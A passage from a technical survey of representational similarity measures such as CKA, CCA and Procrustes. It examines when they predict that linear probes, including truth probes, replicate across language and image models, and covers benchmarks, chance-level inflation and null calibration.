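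Researchers can check how much a property contributes to CKA by computing the model's alignment with that property's labels, a measure Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) describe in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*. For balanced labels t of +1 and −1, the alignment is tᵀKt / (n‖K‖_F). In model X it is 0.994 for topic and 0.11 for truth, although a probe decodes both perfectly. When the alignment with truth is this low, a high CKA with another model is almost no evidence that a truth probe would replicate there.

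### Changing the penalty

Harvey and colleagues obtain CCA from the same derivation by setting G = XᵀX/n. The penalty then depends on the size of the readout's scores and not directly on the size of its weights. The readout becomes X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀt, the ordinary least-squares prediction of the labels. It recovers any labels that a linear readout can produce exactly, however little variance they have. Topic and truth therefore both get the value 1 in models X and Z, and the similarity score between the two models is 1. For two models of equal width, the normalised agreement is the mean squared canonical correlation.

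Penalising both scores and weights, with G = XᵀX/n + λI, gives ridge regression, a common way of training linear probes. The GULP measure uses the same penalty but reports the average squared difference between the readouts instead of their agreement. A direction with variance c gets weight c/(c + λ), so λ controls how much low-variance directions count. The table shows the normalised agreement for the three models.

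| Penalty | X and Y | X and Z |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only (CKA) | 0.994 | 0.22 |
| Both, λ = 1 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Both, λ = 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.996 |
| Scores only (CCA) | 0.71 | 1 |

As λ falls, the ranking reverses and comes to match how well a truth probe can perform. This suggests using the same penalty in the similarity measure as in the probe. But the derivation does not cover logistic regression, and Harvey and colleagues leave classifiers to future work.

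In its usual form, CCA does not reveal the missing property in this example. It averages the correlations, and Y has only one coordinate, so the only correlation equals 1. The score of 0.71 does reveal the property, but only because its normalisation accounts for both widths. Kornblith and colleagues identified a more serious problem with CCA: when there are fewer inputs than coordinates, least squares can fit any labels.

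### Best cases, worst cases and Procrustes

An average can hide a task on which the models disagree completely, so Harvey and colleagues also derive the extremes. Write R_X = XG⁻¹Xᵀ/n for the matrix that turns labels into the first model's readout, and R_Y for its counterpart. The agreement on a task is tᵀR_XR_Yt. Only the symmetric part of a matrix affects such an expression, so among all t of length 1 the best and worst agreements are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of

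½ (R_XR_Y + R_YR_X)

For X and Y under CKA's penalty, topic is the task with the highest value and truth has the lowest, which is 0. Neither value is much use for probing, because a single shared direction can make the highest value large, and the lowest can never be above zero. A constant label always gives a readout of zero once the activations are centred.

Procrustes distance gives a firmer guarantee, but only in one direction. Scale both models' activations to a total variance of 1 and call the Procrustes distance between them P. It ranges from 0 to √2, or about 1.41. Let D² be the average squared difference between the two models' readouts, using CKA's penalty with b = 1 after this scaling. Harvey and colleagues prove that

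P⁴ / r ≤ D² ≤ (4P² − P⁴) / r

Here r is the participation ratio of R_X − R_Y, roughly the number of directions over which the difference between the models is spread. For models scaled this way, r is at least 2. D² must therefore be small whenever P is small, but when r is large, P need not be small even if D² is. For example, if D² is 0.02, P lies between 0.10 and 0.45 when r is 2, and between 0.77 and 1.19 when r is 100.

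A small Procrustes distance is thus stronger evidence than a small average difference between readouts, but it still gives more weight to high-variance directions. The Procrustes distance P is 0.32 between models X and Y and 0.89 between X and Z, so it also ranks Y, the model without truth, as closer to X.

### Defining similarity for a particular task

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define similarity relative to a task and to a family of predictors V, such as all linear probes. Let H_V(T | A) be the lowest average log loss that a predictor in V can achieve on labels T given activations A. The usable information in A about T is the reduction in loss compared with having no activations:

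I_V(A → T) = H_V(T | nothing) − H_V(T | A)

Two models with activations A and B are functionally similar for T if neither adds usable information to the other:

I_V(B → T | A) = I_V(A → T | B) = 0

With linear probes, models X and Y are functionally similar for topic but not for truth, since giving the probe X's activations as well as Y's reduces the loss on truth from 0.69 to 0. Models X and Z are functionally similar for both. This definition of similarity suits replication with retrained probes better than CKA does, because it specifies both the labels and the kind of probe.

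Almudévar and Ortega connect the definition to stitching, in which a simple learned map (the stitch) feeds one model's activations into the later part of another. If V consists of the second model's output stage, alone or preceded by an allowed stitch, any extra loss after stitching is the usable information the first model lacks. Researchers have to test both directions, because a stitch can turn X into Y by dropping a coordinate, but no stitch can turn Y back into X. Insulla and colleagues bound the extra loss in terms of kernel alignment, provided the rest of the second network doesn't amplify small differences without limit.

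To compare representations without choosing a task, Almudévar and Ortega ask how well one model's activations can reconstruct the other's:

S(A → B) = 1 − (smallest mean squared error in predicting B from A) / (variance of B)

The score is the lower of the values for the two directions. If the family V contains only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, the score is 0.90 for X and Y and 0.36 for X and Z. If V contains all affine maps, the score for X and Y stays at 0.90, but the score for X and Z rises to 1. Enlarging V can raise the score but never lower it, so two models may look different under a restricted family and identical under a larger one.

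CKA behaves like a measure that allows only rotation and rescaling. Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained vision models. Among fully connected networks, the score for rotation and rescaling accounted for 94 percent of the variation in CKA. A linear probe is more flexible because it can offset any stretching by changing its weights.

They also prove that if predictors in V can map each model exactly onto the other, the two are functionally similar for every task that is a fixed function of the input. In their experiments, stitching accuracy almost always stayed above 95 percent of the original when the reconstruction score was close to 1, though high accuracy was also common when the score was low. But these tests used the categories the networks had been trained to recognise, or broader groupings of them, which probably account for much of the variance. A property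 that a model carries incidentally could disappear while the score stays high, as truth does in model Y. The experiments also included no transformers.

All these results concern what a readout can extract. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) stresses that CKA, RSA and Procrustes were never meant to establish that two systems work the same way internally.

### When identical outputs guarantee matching probes

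If two language models assign the same probability to every next token after every text, their last-layer activations must match up to a linear map, under conditions specified in identifiability theory.

A language model turns its last-layer activation f(x) for a text x into probabilities by comparing it with an output vector g(y) for each token y:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σᵧ′ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

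Choose a reference token y₀ and take the log of the ratio of two probabilities. The denominator cancels, which leaves

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

If a second model of the same width m, with activations f′ and output vectors g′, gives identical probabilities, then the right-hand sides are equal for every token. Pick m tokens whose difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent. Put these vectors in the columns of a matrix L, and the second model's in L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and since L is invertible,

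f(x) = A f′(x), with A = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ

A probe w on the first model has an exact counterpart Aᵀw on the second, because w · f(x) = (Aᵀw) · f′(x). By this argument, a result much like Lee and Kondor's follows directly from the output probabilities.

The derivation needs m independent difference vectors. It also needs activations that span all m dimensions, which ensures that A is invertible. Together these are called the diversity condition. The first requirement can hold only if the vocabulary is larger than the width, as it is in language models. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, give the example of GPT-2, whose vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens far exceeds its width.

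*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and allows the models to have different widths. It shows that two models have identical output distributions exactly when an invertible linear map relates the parts of their activations that affect the outputs. The remaining parts can differ arbitrarily, so a probe that depends on information the output stage ignores may have no counterpart in the other model.

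Their definition of linear probing also differs from the usual one. They append a question to a text, such as "Is the text written in English?", and call the model linearly probeable for that question if a linear function of its activation before the question reproduces the probabilities it would then give to "yes" and "no". Under a condition that keeps the probe within the output-relevant parts of the activation, either all models with the same output distribution are linearly probeable for the question or none are. For truth, such a probe would recover the model's own answer, even when it is wrong, whereas most truth probes are trained on factual labels.

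The theorem also assumes a shared vocabulary. Marconato and colleagues expect that a version may hold for the tokens two vocabularies share, but have not proved it. The larger obstacle is that two separately trained models never have exactly the same output distribution.

### Why similar outputs are not enough

Nielsen and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail completely when two models' output distributions are close but not identical. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average difference between the two models' log probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities.

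In a two-dimensional version of their construction, the tokens' output vectors all have length ρ and point in different directions around a circle. Each input's activation lies closest to the vector of its most likely token. A second model has the same vectors in a different order around the circle, with the activations moved to match. Both models assign the highest probability to the same token for every input. As ρ grows, that token's probability approaches 1 in both models, so the KL divergence between their outputs approaches 0. The activations don't change as ρ grows, and no linear map turns one model's activations into the other's.

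In a simulation of this construction, increasing ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. The models differ in how they rank unlikely tokens, which barely affects the KL divergence.

Nielsen and colleagues found a milder version of this in image classifiers they trained with only two numbers in the last layer. In one, the activations for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships, and in another between those for automobiles and horses. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between them was only 0.55. Two numbers leave very little room for ten categories, so this is weak evidence about how often large models diverge. In separate experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

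A follow-up connects the theory directly to probes. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities, after centring them for each input. Let d² be the average squared distance between two models' logits. For models of width m, they prove that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (mμ)

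where μ is the m-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance of the first model's logits. They also bound the loss of a new probe. If a linear probe on the first model reproduces a property's probabilities exactly, then the best linear probe on the second has a KL divergence from them of at most ½‖B‖²d². The matrix B expresses the probe's weights as combinations of the output vectors, and ‖B‖ is the most by which it can stretch a vector. The guarantee is weak for properties in directions that hardly affect the logits, since B is then large.

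KL divergence bounds d² only if every token's probability is at least some floor τ, and the bound is then 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million.

The follow-up shows that a probing result can fail badly to replicate between models that behave alike. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks to recognise 33 classes of bird and an attribute of each image, such as crest colour. They then trained student networks to copy only these teachers' class predictions, and fitted new linear probes for the attribute.

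| Network | Class accuracy | Attribute probe accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Chance accuracy for the attribute is 0.03. The first kind of student classified birds slightly better than its teacher but lost almost all linearly readable information about the attribute. The other students kept most of it, but their probes were 17 to 20 points less accurate than the teacher's despite a mean canonical correlation of 0.99. These were image models with ten numbers in the last layer, and the experiment has not been repeated on language models.

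Identifiability results also apply only to the last layer, whereas truth probes often work best in the middle of a network. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending these results to intermediate layers as an open problem. So no theorem yet guarantees that a typical truth probe has a counterpart in another model, even if the two models have identical outputs.

### Similar geometry without shared coordinates

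*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial languages to make predictions about intermediate layers. In each language, a hierarchy of rules turns abstract symbols into sentences of individual tokens. Two languages share the upper rules but have different lower rules and vocabularies, so a sentence and its translation have the same abstract structure. Doshi and colleagues worked out the optimal method of predicting the next token and compared its successive steps with the layers of small transformers trained on both languages.

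In theory and in the trained models, representations of translations were most similar in the middle layers. By that point the network has inferred the shared symbols, but it still keeps language-specific details for later predictions, so the similarity was never perfect. The comparison used neighbour-based measures instead of CKA.

A probe can fail to transfer between languages even when their geometries are similar, because a model can store a shared symbol along different directions in each language. Doshi and colleagues trained probes for shared symbols on one language and tested them unchanged on the other. Without sentences that mixed the two languages, more training data made the geometries more similar but hardly improved transfer. Adding mixed sentences aligned the coordinates, and the amount of data required was inversely proportional to the rate of mixing. Two transformers trained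 separately, one on each language, also developed similar geometries, so a high similarity score does not mean that a frozen probe will transfer without a fitted map.

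## Tests of whether the similarity measures can be trusted

In the worked example with three models, CKA was 0.994 between a model that encoded truth and one that did not. CKA might be less likely to miss such a difference in real networks, since a property that a network uses may also account for much of the variation in its activations. Researchers have tested this by altering networks in known ways and checking whether the similarity scores change accordingly.

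### Deleting information from BERT

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt were the first to test similarity measures using probe accuracy as the ground truth. They wanted a measure to respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity). They tested linear CKA, Procrustes and PWCCA on BERT, an early language model with 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation.

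The specificity test compared pairs of BERT models trained from different random seeds. Such models behave much alike, so layer 7 of one should be closer to layer 7 of the other than to distant layers of its own network. PWCCA failed this test because it measured a greater distance between the two seventh layers than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same network. Under CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or 10 of its own network. Under Procrustes, this was true only when the other layer was four or five steps from layer 7.

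To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a probe on the rest to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative. They then looked for the point at which the altered layer was further from the original than the last layers of two models trained with different seeds are from each other. Before that point, the damage looks no bigger than ordinary variation between training runs.

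| Measure | Components deleted by that point | Components left, out of 768 | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | about 346 | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |

The probe scored 80 percent on the intact layer, 30 points above chance. By the time the change in CKA became noticeable, the probe had lost more than half of that advantage. A researcher who treats two models as equivalent because their CKA is as high as that between two seeds could therefore miss a severe loss of information.

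Deleting the smallest components is a harsh test for CKA because it removes the variation to which CKA gives little weight. Ding and colleagues therefore built a broader set of benchmarks. In each, they took the best-performing representation as a reference, measured every other representation's distance from it, and checked whether larger distances went with larger differences in accuracy. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if distance and accuracy difference put the representations in the same order.

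| What varied between the BERT models | Accuracy compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Seed and layer | Probe: sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe: sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Model: sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
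| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Model: sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Model: sentence pairs with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

Procrustes had the best average across the language tests, at 0.580, compared with 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA. The margins are small, but Procrustes was never far behind the best measure, while CKA and PWCCA each had a clear weakness.

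Probe accuracy varies a lot between layers and only a little between seeds, so a measure can reach the correlations near 0.9 in the first two rows just by distinguishing early layers from late ones. Replication usually involves different models at comparable layers. The last three rows are closer to that case, and their correlations are moderate at best and sometimes close to zero. These rows are only indirect evidence, though, because they use the accuracy of the whole model on unusual inputs instead of the accuracy of a probe. Ding and colleagues also note that accuracy varied less between models in the last two tests, which makes a correlation harder to find.

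### The ReSi benchmark

A later benchmark, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), compared many more measures, 24 in all, on networks for text, images and graphs. Two of its six tests use models that differ only in their random seed, and check whether similarity tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three others use groups of models with different training, and check whether a measure rates models from the same group as more similar than models from different groups. In one of these, some groups train on partly random labels. In another, the training data contain a shortcut that gives away the label more reliably for some groups than for others. In the third, some groups train on altered inputs. The last of the six tests checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart.

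No measure ranked first on every type of model. CKA ranked first on language models, eighth on image models and eleventh on graph models. Jaccard similarity, a relative of mutual k-nearest neighbours, ranked first on image models but twelfth on language models. Measures based on CCA generally did worse than CKA, Procrustes and the neighbour-based measures. This partly agrees with a test described in the earlier survey by Klabunde and colleagues. Researchers deleted neurons from image networks and found that CKA and Procrustes tracked the effect on behaviour better than CCA did.

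CKA ranked first on language models but did not do well on every language test. The table shows results for BERT models fine-tuned to classify sentiment. The three middle rows give the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when a measure separates the groups perfectly. The other rows give rank correlations.

| Test | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.33 | 0.17 |
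| Differences in predictions | 0.48 | 0.40 | −0.32 | 0.54 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Altered inputs | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The shortcut test, which checks whether a measure can distinguish models that rely on different features for the same task, is the most relevant to probing. CKA separated the groups of models perfectly on an image network but scored only 0.38 on BERT. If one model relies on a telltale word and another on the meaning of the sentence, a probe may behave very differently in the two, and CKA may barely reflect the difference.

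Preprocessing also affects the scores. In the random-label test on BERT, Procrustes distance scored 0.49 when Klabunde and colleagues scaled both models' activations to the same overall size, and 0.86 when they did not. The size of the activations evidently depended on how the models had been trained.

ReSi covers only the last hidden layer of models trained as classifiers, and its largest language model has 1.7 billion parameters. Truth probes often work best in the middle layers of larger models, where the measures could rank differently.

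### Changing CKA without changing behaviour

A single unusual input can dominate CKA. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when two tables of activations are identical except that some inputs have moved a long way in one of them. Let ρ be the share of inputs that stay where they are, and move all the others by a distance c in the same direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between the original table and the altered one approaches

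ρ / (1 − ρ) · ‖m‖² / (average of ‖x‖²) · √r

Here x is a centred activation in the original table, and m is the average of the centred activations that stay in place. The participation ratio r = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² estimates how many directions carry most of the variation, where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component.

The formula also applies to a single outlier. CKA centres the activations, so moving all but one of them has the same effect as moving that one the opposite way. For one outlier among the 1,594 city statements, ρ / (1 − ρ) is 1/1,593. If the outlier started at a typical distance from the centre and r is 100, CKA falls to about 0.006, even though the other 1,593 activations have not moved relative to one another.

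Outliers can also raise CKA. If the same input lies far from all the others in both models, it dominates both tables of inner products, and the score approaches 1 regardless of the other inputs. Davari and colleagues cite a finding by Nguyen and colleagues that a few dominant inputs caused the high CKA between later layers of large networks. Recomputing the score without the inputs furthest from the centre is a simple check for both problems.

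The formula implies that a frozen probe can transfer perfectly between two models even when their CKA is very low. Suppose the second model is identical to the first except that the representation of every true statement has moved a long way in a direction at right angles to the truth probe's weights. The probe gives every statement the same score as before. Half the statements have stayed in place, so the formula's first factor is 1. If ‖m‖² is 1 percent of the average squared length and r is 25, CKA approaches 0.05.

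These shifts could occur naturally, and they would not affect the next layer if its weights were at right angles to them. According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, Davari and colleagues deliberately altered several layers of a network to produce CKA scores chosen in advance, with almost no effect on the network's behaviour.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for language models trained to have low CKA with one another. Their activations became dissimilar, but their outputs stayed very similar. CKA between the gradients of the next-token prediction loss also stayed high, which suggests that the models still solved the task in much the same way. In image classifiers, however, the same training objective lowered gradient similarity.

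These experiments show that a low CKA score is not enough to conclude that two models work differently. They don't measure how often CKA is misleading in practice, because developers don't normally train released models against it.

### Shared features in different arrangements

CKA can also be low because two models pack the same features into their activations differently. A network can represent more features than its activations have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This works as long as only a few features are active at a time.

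Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of small networks on 64 artificial features. With 32 neurons each, both networks represented nearly all the features but distributed them differently across their neurons. Longon and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation as a combination of a few entries from a larger dictionary. Matching dictionary entries between the networks gave a much higher similarity than matching neurons. In networks with only 8 neurons, which shared fewer features, matching dictionary entries gave a lower similarity than matching neurons.

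Longon and colleagues repeated the comparison on image networks trained from different seeds. Using dictionary entries raised the similarity at both layers they tested in a vision transformer and at a late layer of ResNet50, but lowered it at a middle layer of ResNet50. They suggest that the middle layer had little superposition to undo, so errors in the autoencoder lowered the similarity more than undoing superposition raised it.

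These experiments used linear regression and a measure that pairs up individual neurons. They did not test CKA, which ignores rotations and so could be immune to the problem. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, showed that it is not. Suppose both models represent the same p features, collected in a vector z, and compress them into d numbers. Their activations are Az and Bz, where A and B are matrices with d rows and p columns. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then with many inputs

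CKA ≈ tr(G_A G_B) / √(tr(G_A²) · tr(G_B²)), where G_A = AᵀA and G_B = BᵀB

G_A measures how much the directions of each pair of features overlap in the first model, and G_B does the same for the second. The formula now depends only on these two patterns of overlap, not on the features themselves.

To see how low the score can get, suppose each model assigns its directions at random. The numerator equals the sum of the squared entries of BAᵀ. There are d² entries, and if the entries of A and B have variance 1, each has an expected square of p, which gives d²p. The same kind of calculation gives about dp(d + p) for the denominator, so

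CKA ≈ d / (d + p)

Two models of width 4,096 that represent the same 40,960 features would have a CKA of about 0.09. In simulations, Liu and colleagues also found that pairs of models with identical features could score lower than pairs with only some features in common, if the models with identical features compressed them more.

This is close to a worst case, because real features are correlated and differ in variance, and models with similar training may arrange them in similar ways. Liu and colleagues also compared two pretrained image models, DINO and CLIP. For most of the layers and model pairs they tested, one model's dictionary entries predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. But they had trained the autoencoders partly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's, and each dictionary had twice as many entries as the activations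 had dimensions. Both choices could have improved the prediction even without superposition.

How much this matters depends on whether the replication trains a new probe or reuses a frozen one. A new probe can find a feature's direction in the second model wherever it lies, so a CKA score lowered by superposition would wrongly suggest that the result won't replicate. Moving a frozen probe is harder because a linear map between the models would lose some of the information the probe uses. In the simulations, linear regression from one model to the other got worse as CKA fell.

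### Scores for unrelated activations

Superposition and outliers can make CKA too low, but small samples make it too high. Suppose the activations of two models are unrelated, and each consists of d independent numbers with variance 1. In both tables of inner products, the similarity of an input to itself is about d. The similarity of two different inputs averages 0, with a typical size of √d. When CKA multiplies the tables entry by entry, the products for different inputs cancel out on average, but the n products on the diagonal add up to nd². The squared size of each table is about nd² + n²d, so

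CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

For models of width 4,096, the score expected by chance is therefore:

| Number of inputs | CKA of unrelated activations |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 1,594 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 |

A CKA of 0.75 on the 1,594 city statements could thus mean almost nothing. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a version for models of unequal width, d₁ and d₂:

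CKA ≈ √(d₁d₂ / ((n + d₁ + 1)(n + d₂ + 1)))

For widths of 4,096 and 2,304 and the same statements, it gives 0.65.

The numbers in a real activation are far from independent. A few directions usually carry much of the variation, so the effective dimension is lower than the width, which lowers the chance score. Repeating the calculation with unequal variances replaces d with the participation ratio r, giving a chance score of about r / (n + r). With r = 100 and 1,594 statements, this is 0.06. Because r varies between models, layers and datasets, researchers should measure the chance score on their own data instead of calculating it from the width.

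Murphy and colleagues showed how misleading the ordinary CKA score can be on real data. They compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings from people looking at the same pictures. For magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, CKA was the same whether the recordings were matched with the correct pictures or with randomly shuffled ones. For functional MRI, the correct matching scored only slightly higher.

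Debiased CKA largely solves this problem by leaving out each input's similarity to itself, which causes the inflation. In the brain experiment, debiased CKA was about 0 for all shuffled recordings and for correctly matched MEG recordings, and slightly above 0 for correctly matched functional MRI recordings. There is little reason to report ordinary CKA alone unless the inputs far outnumber the activation's dimensions.

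### Null calibration

Debiasing works only for CKA and doesn't account for searching through many layers. Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works with any similarity measure and accounts for this search.

They call the first problem the width confounder. At a fixed number of inputs, wider models get higher scores by chance. They prove that even if two models share a real signal, with a true CKA of 0.25 for example, the measured score approaches 1 as the models get wider and the number of inputs stays the same. Mutual k-nearest neighbours has a much lower baseline of k / (n − 1), whatever the width, which is about 0.01 for 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

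The second problem, the depth confounder, arises when researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best score. Comparing a 32-layer model with a 26-layer one gives 832 pairs, and the highest of 832 chance scores will be well above the average. Deeper models have more pairs, so their maximum scores tend to be higher. In simulations with unrelated random layers, Gröger and colleagues found that the highest CKA rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128.

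The correction for a single pair of layers has four steps.

1. Compute the similarity score s with the inputs correctly matched.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in one model and recompute the score. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Sort all the scores, including the original one, and find the threshold τ that separates the top 5 percent from the rest.
4. Report the calibrated score, (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

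A raw CKA of 0.80 is rescaled to 0.78 if the threshold is 0.10, but to only 0.26 if the threshold is 0.73. A perfect match still scores 1. The p-value is the share of scores, including the original, that are at least as high as the original.

If the reported result is the maximum over many pairs of layers, the test must repeat that search for each shuffle. Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to every layer of the second model, recompute the score for every pair and record the highest. They then compare the real maximum with these shuffled maxima. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum is not enough, and in their simulations the maximum calibrated this way still rose with depth.

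The method agreed closely with debiased CKA in the tests where both apply, and it kept false positives at or below 5 percent. It is also fast. For linear CKA, 200 shuffles took about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card. It is a good default for researchers who compare models, particularly if they search for the best layer.

Passing the test doesn't show much, however, because shuffling destroys every relationship between the two models, including trivial ones. Two models that encode only the name of the city in each statement would easily beat the shuffled scores. The method also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, and Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for grouped data. Shuffling the city statements only within each country would preserve much of the shared topic information, so a score above the resulting threshold would have to come from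 something more specific.

### Do models converge?

Gröger and colleagues used their method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even if some learn from images and others from text. If that is true, there is reason to expect probing results to replicate, since large models would represent a property such as truth in similar ways.

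Gröger and colleagues followed the original procedure with 1,024 pairs of images and texts. They ran the images through five families of vision model and the texts through three families of language model, which gave 204 pairs of models. For each pair, they took the highest similarity over all layers. The table shows how strongly these scores correlated with the capability of the language model. The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of models.

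| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with RBF kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-nearest neighbours (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

After calibration, the trend largely disappeared in the global measures, which compare the whole layout of the activations, but hardly changed in shared neighbours. Even debiased CKA had a clear trend before calibration, probably because debiasing doesn't correct for the search over layers.

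Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" alternative, in which networks converge on the same neighbours for each input, but not on the same overall layout. The distances between neighbours don't seem to converge either. CKA with a very narrow RBF kernel, which depends on exact distances between close neighbours, was no higher than chance for most pairs of models.

They present this as refining the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it. Two models with the same overall layout would also have the same neighbours, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, but not the other way round. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, because all 204 pairs were more similar than chance on both global and local measures. Calibration removed most of the trend towards greater similarity, but not the similarity itself. The correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA is also still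 some way from zero.

Superposition may explain part of the pattern. Liu and colleagues point out that compressing features into fewer dimensions distorts large-scale distances more than it changes which inputs are neighbours. Two models could therefore share many features even if their representations match only in which inputs are neighbours. Liu and colleagues have not yet worked out the theory for neighbour-based measures.

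The Aristotelian hypothesis offers less support for probing than the Platonic one would. A linear probe needs a single direction that separates true from false statements across the whole dataset, and shared neighbourhoods do not guarantee one. Neighbours may not even reflect whether a statement is true. If the ten statements closest to "The city of Paris is in France" are all about French cities and half of them are false, two models can share all ten neighbours without either encoding truth. However, these results compare image models with language models. Two language models given the same text have much more in common, so their overall layouts may well be more alike.

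### How the choice of inputs changes the score

Calibration corrects for the number of inputs but not for their content, which can greatly affect the score. In the earlier example, models X and Z encode both topic and truth, while Y encodes only topic. Yet on a mixture of geography and history statements, CKA was far higher between X and Y than between X and Z.

Now suppose a researcher uses only geography statements, half of them true. Topic no longer varies, so centring removes it. The only variation left in X and Z is between true and false statements, so their CKA is 1. Model Y gives every statement the same activation, so its CKA with either model is undefined. The models have not changed, but the new inputs show that X and Z both have a truth direction and that Y lacks one.

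CKA may be more relevant to a probing claim if the inputs differ as little as possible except in the target property. Some unrelated variation will remain, because real statements always differ in other ways. Narrower inputs also make the score weaker evidence about whether two models are similar in general.

The ranking of model pairs by similarity can also change with the inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) tested whether pairs of image models that are relatively similar on one dataset are also relatively similar on another. This consistency depended mainly on the models' training objective, and less on their architecture and size. Linear CKA and an RBF version that emphasises close neighbours gave much the same result. Language models may follow a different pattern, but a high CKA on general web text is weak evidence that two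 models are similar on statements written to test a truth probe.

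## Finding corresponding layers in different models

A probe result comes from one layer of one model. To replicate it, researchers must decide which layer of the second model to probe, and that model may have 28 layers, like Llama-3.2-3B, or 80, like Llama-3.1-70B. A common starting point is an affinity matrix, a table that scores every layer of one model against every layer of the other. For models with n₁ and n₂ layers, it has n₁ rows and n₂ columns, with entries

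Aᵢⱼ = s(layer i of the first model, layer j of the second model)

Any similarity measure, such as CKA or mutual k-nearest neighbours, can score each layer of one model against each layer of the other, using the same inputs for both. If the layers correspond in order, the high scores form a diagonal band from one corner of the resulting table to the opposite one.

### A test with a known answer

When two networks differ only in their random seed, each layer should be most similar to the layer with the same number in the other network. Kornblith and colleagues used this to test similarity measures. They trained ten small image networks and counted how often a layer's most similar layer in each of the other networks had the same number. They then did the same with ten transformers trained to translate English into German, using 75,804 tokens as inputs. Each transformer's encoder had 12 sublayers,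 and the table shows the results for the residual stream after each one.

| Measure | Image networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6% |
| CKA with RBF kernel, σ = 0.2 × median distance | 80.6% | 76.2% |
| CKA with RBF kernel, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 95.2% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% | 84.7% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0% |
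| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9% |

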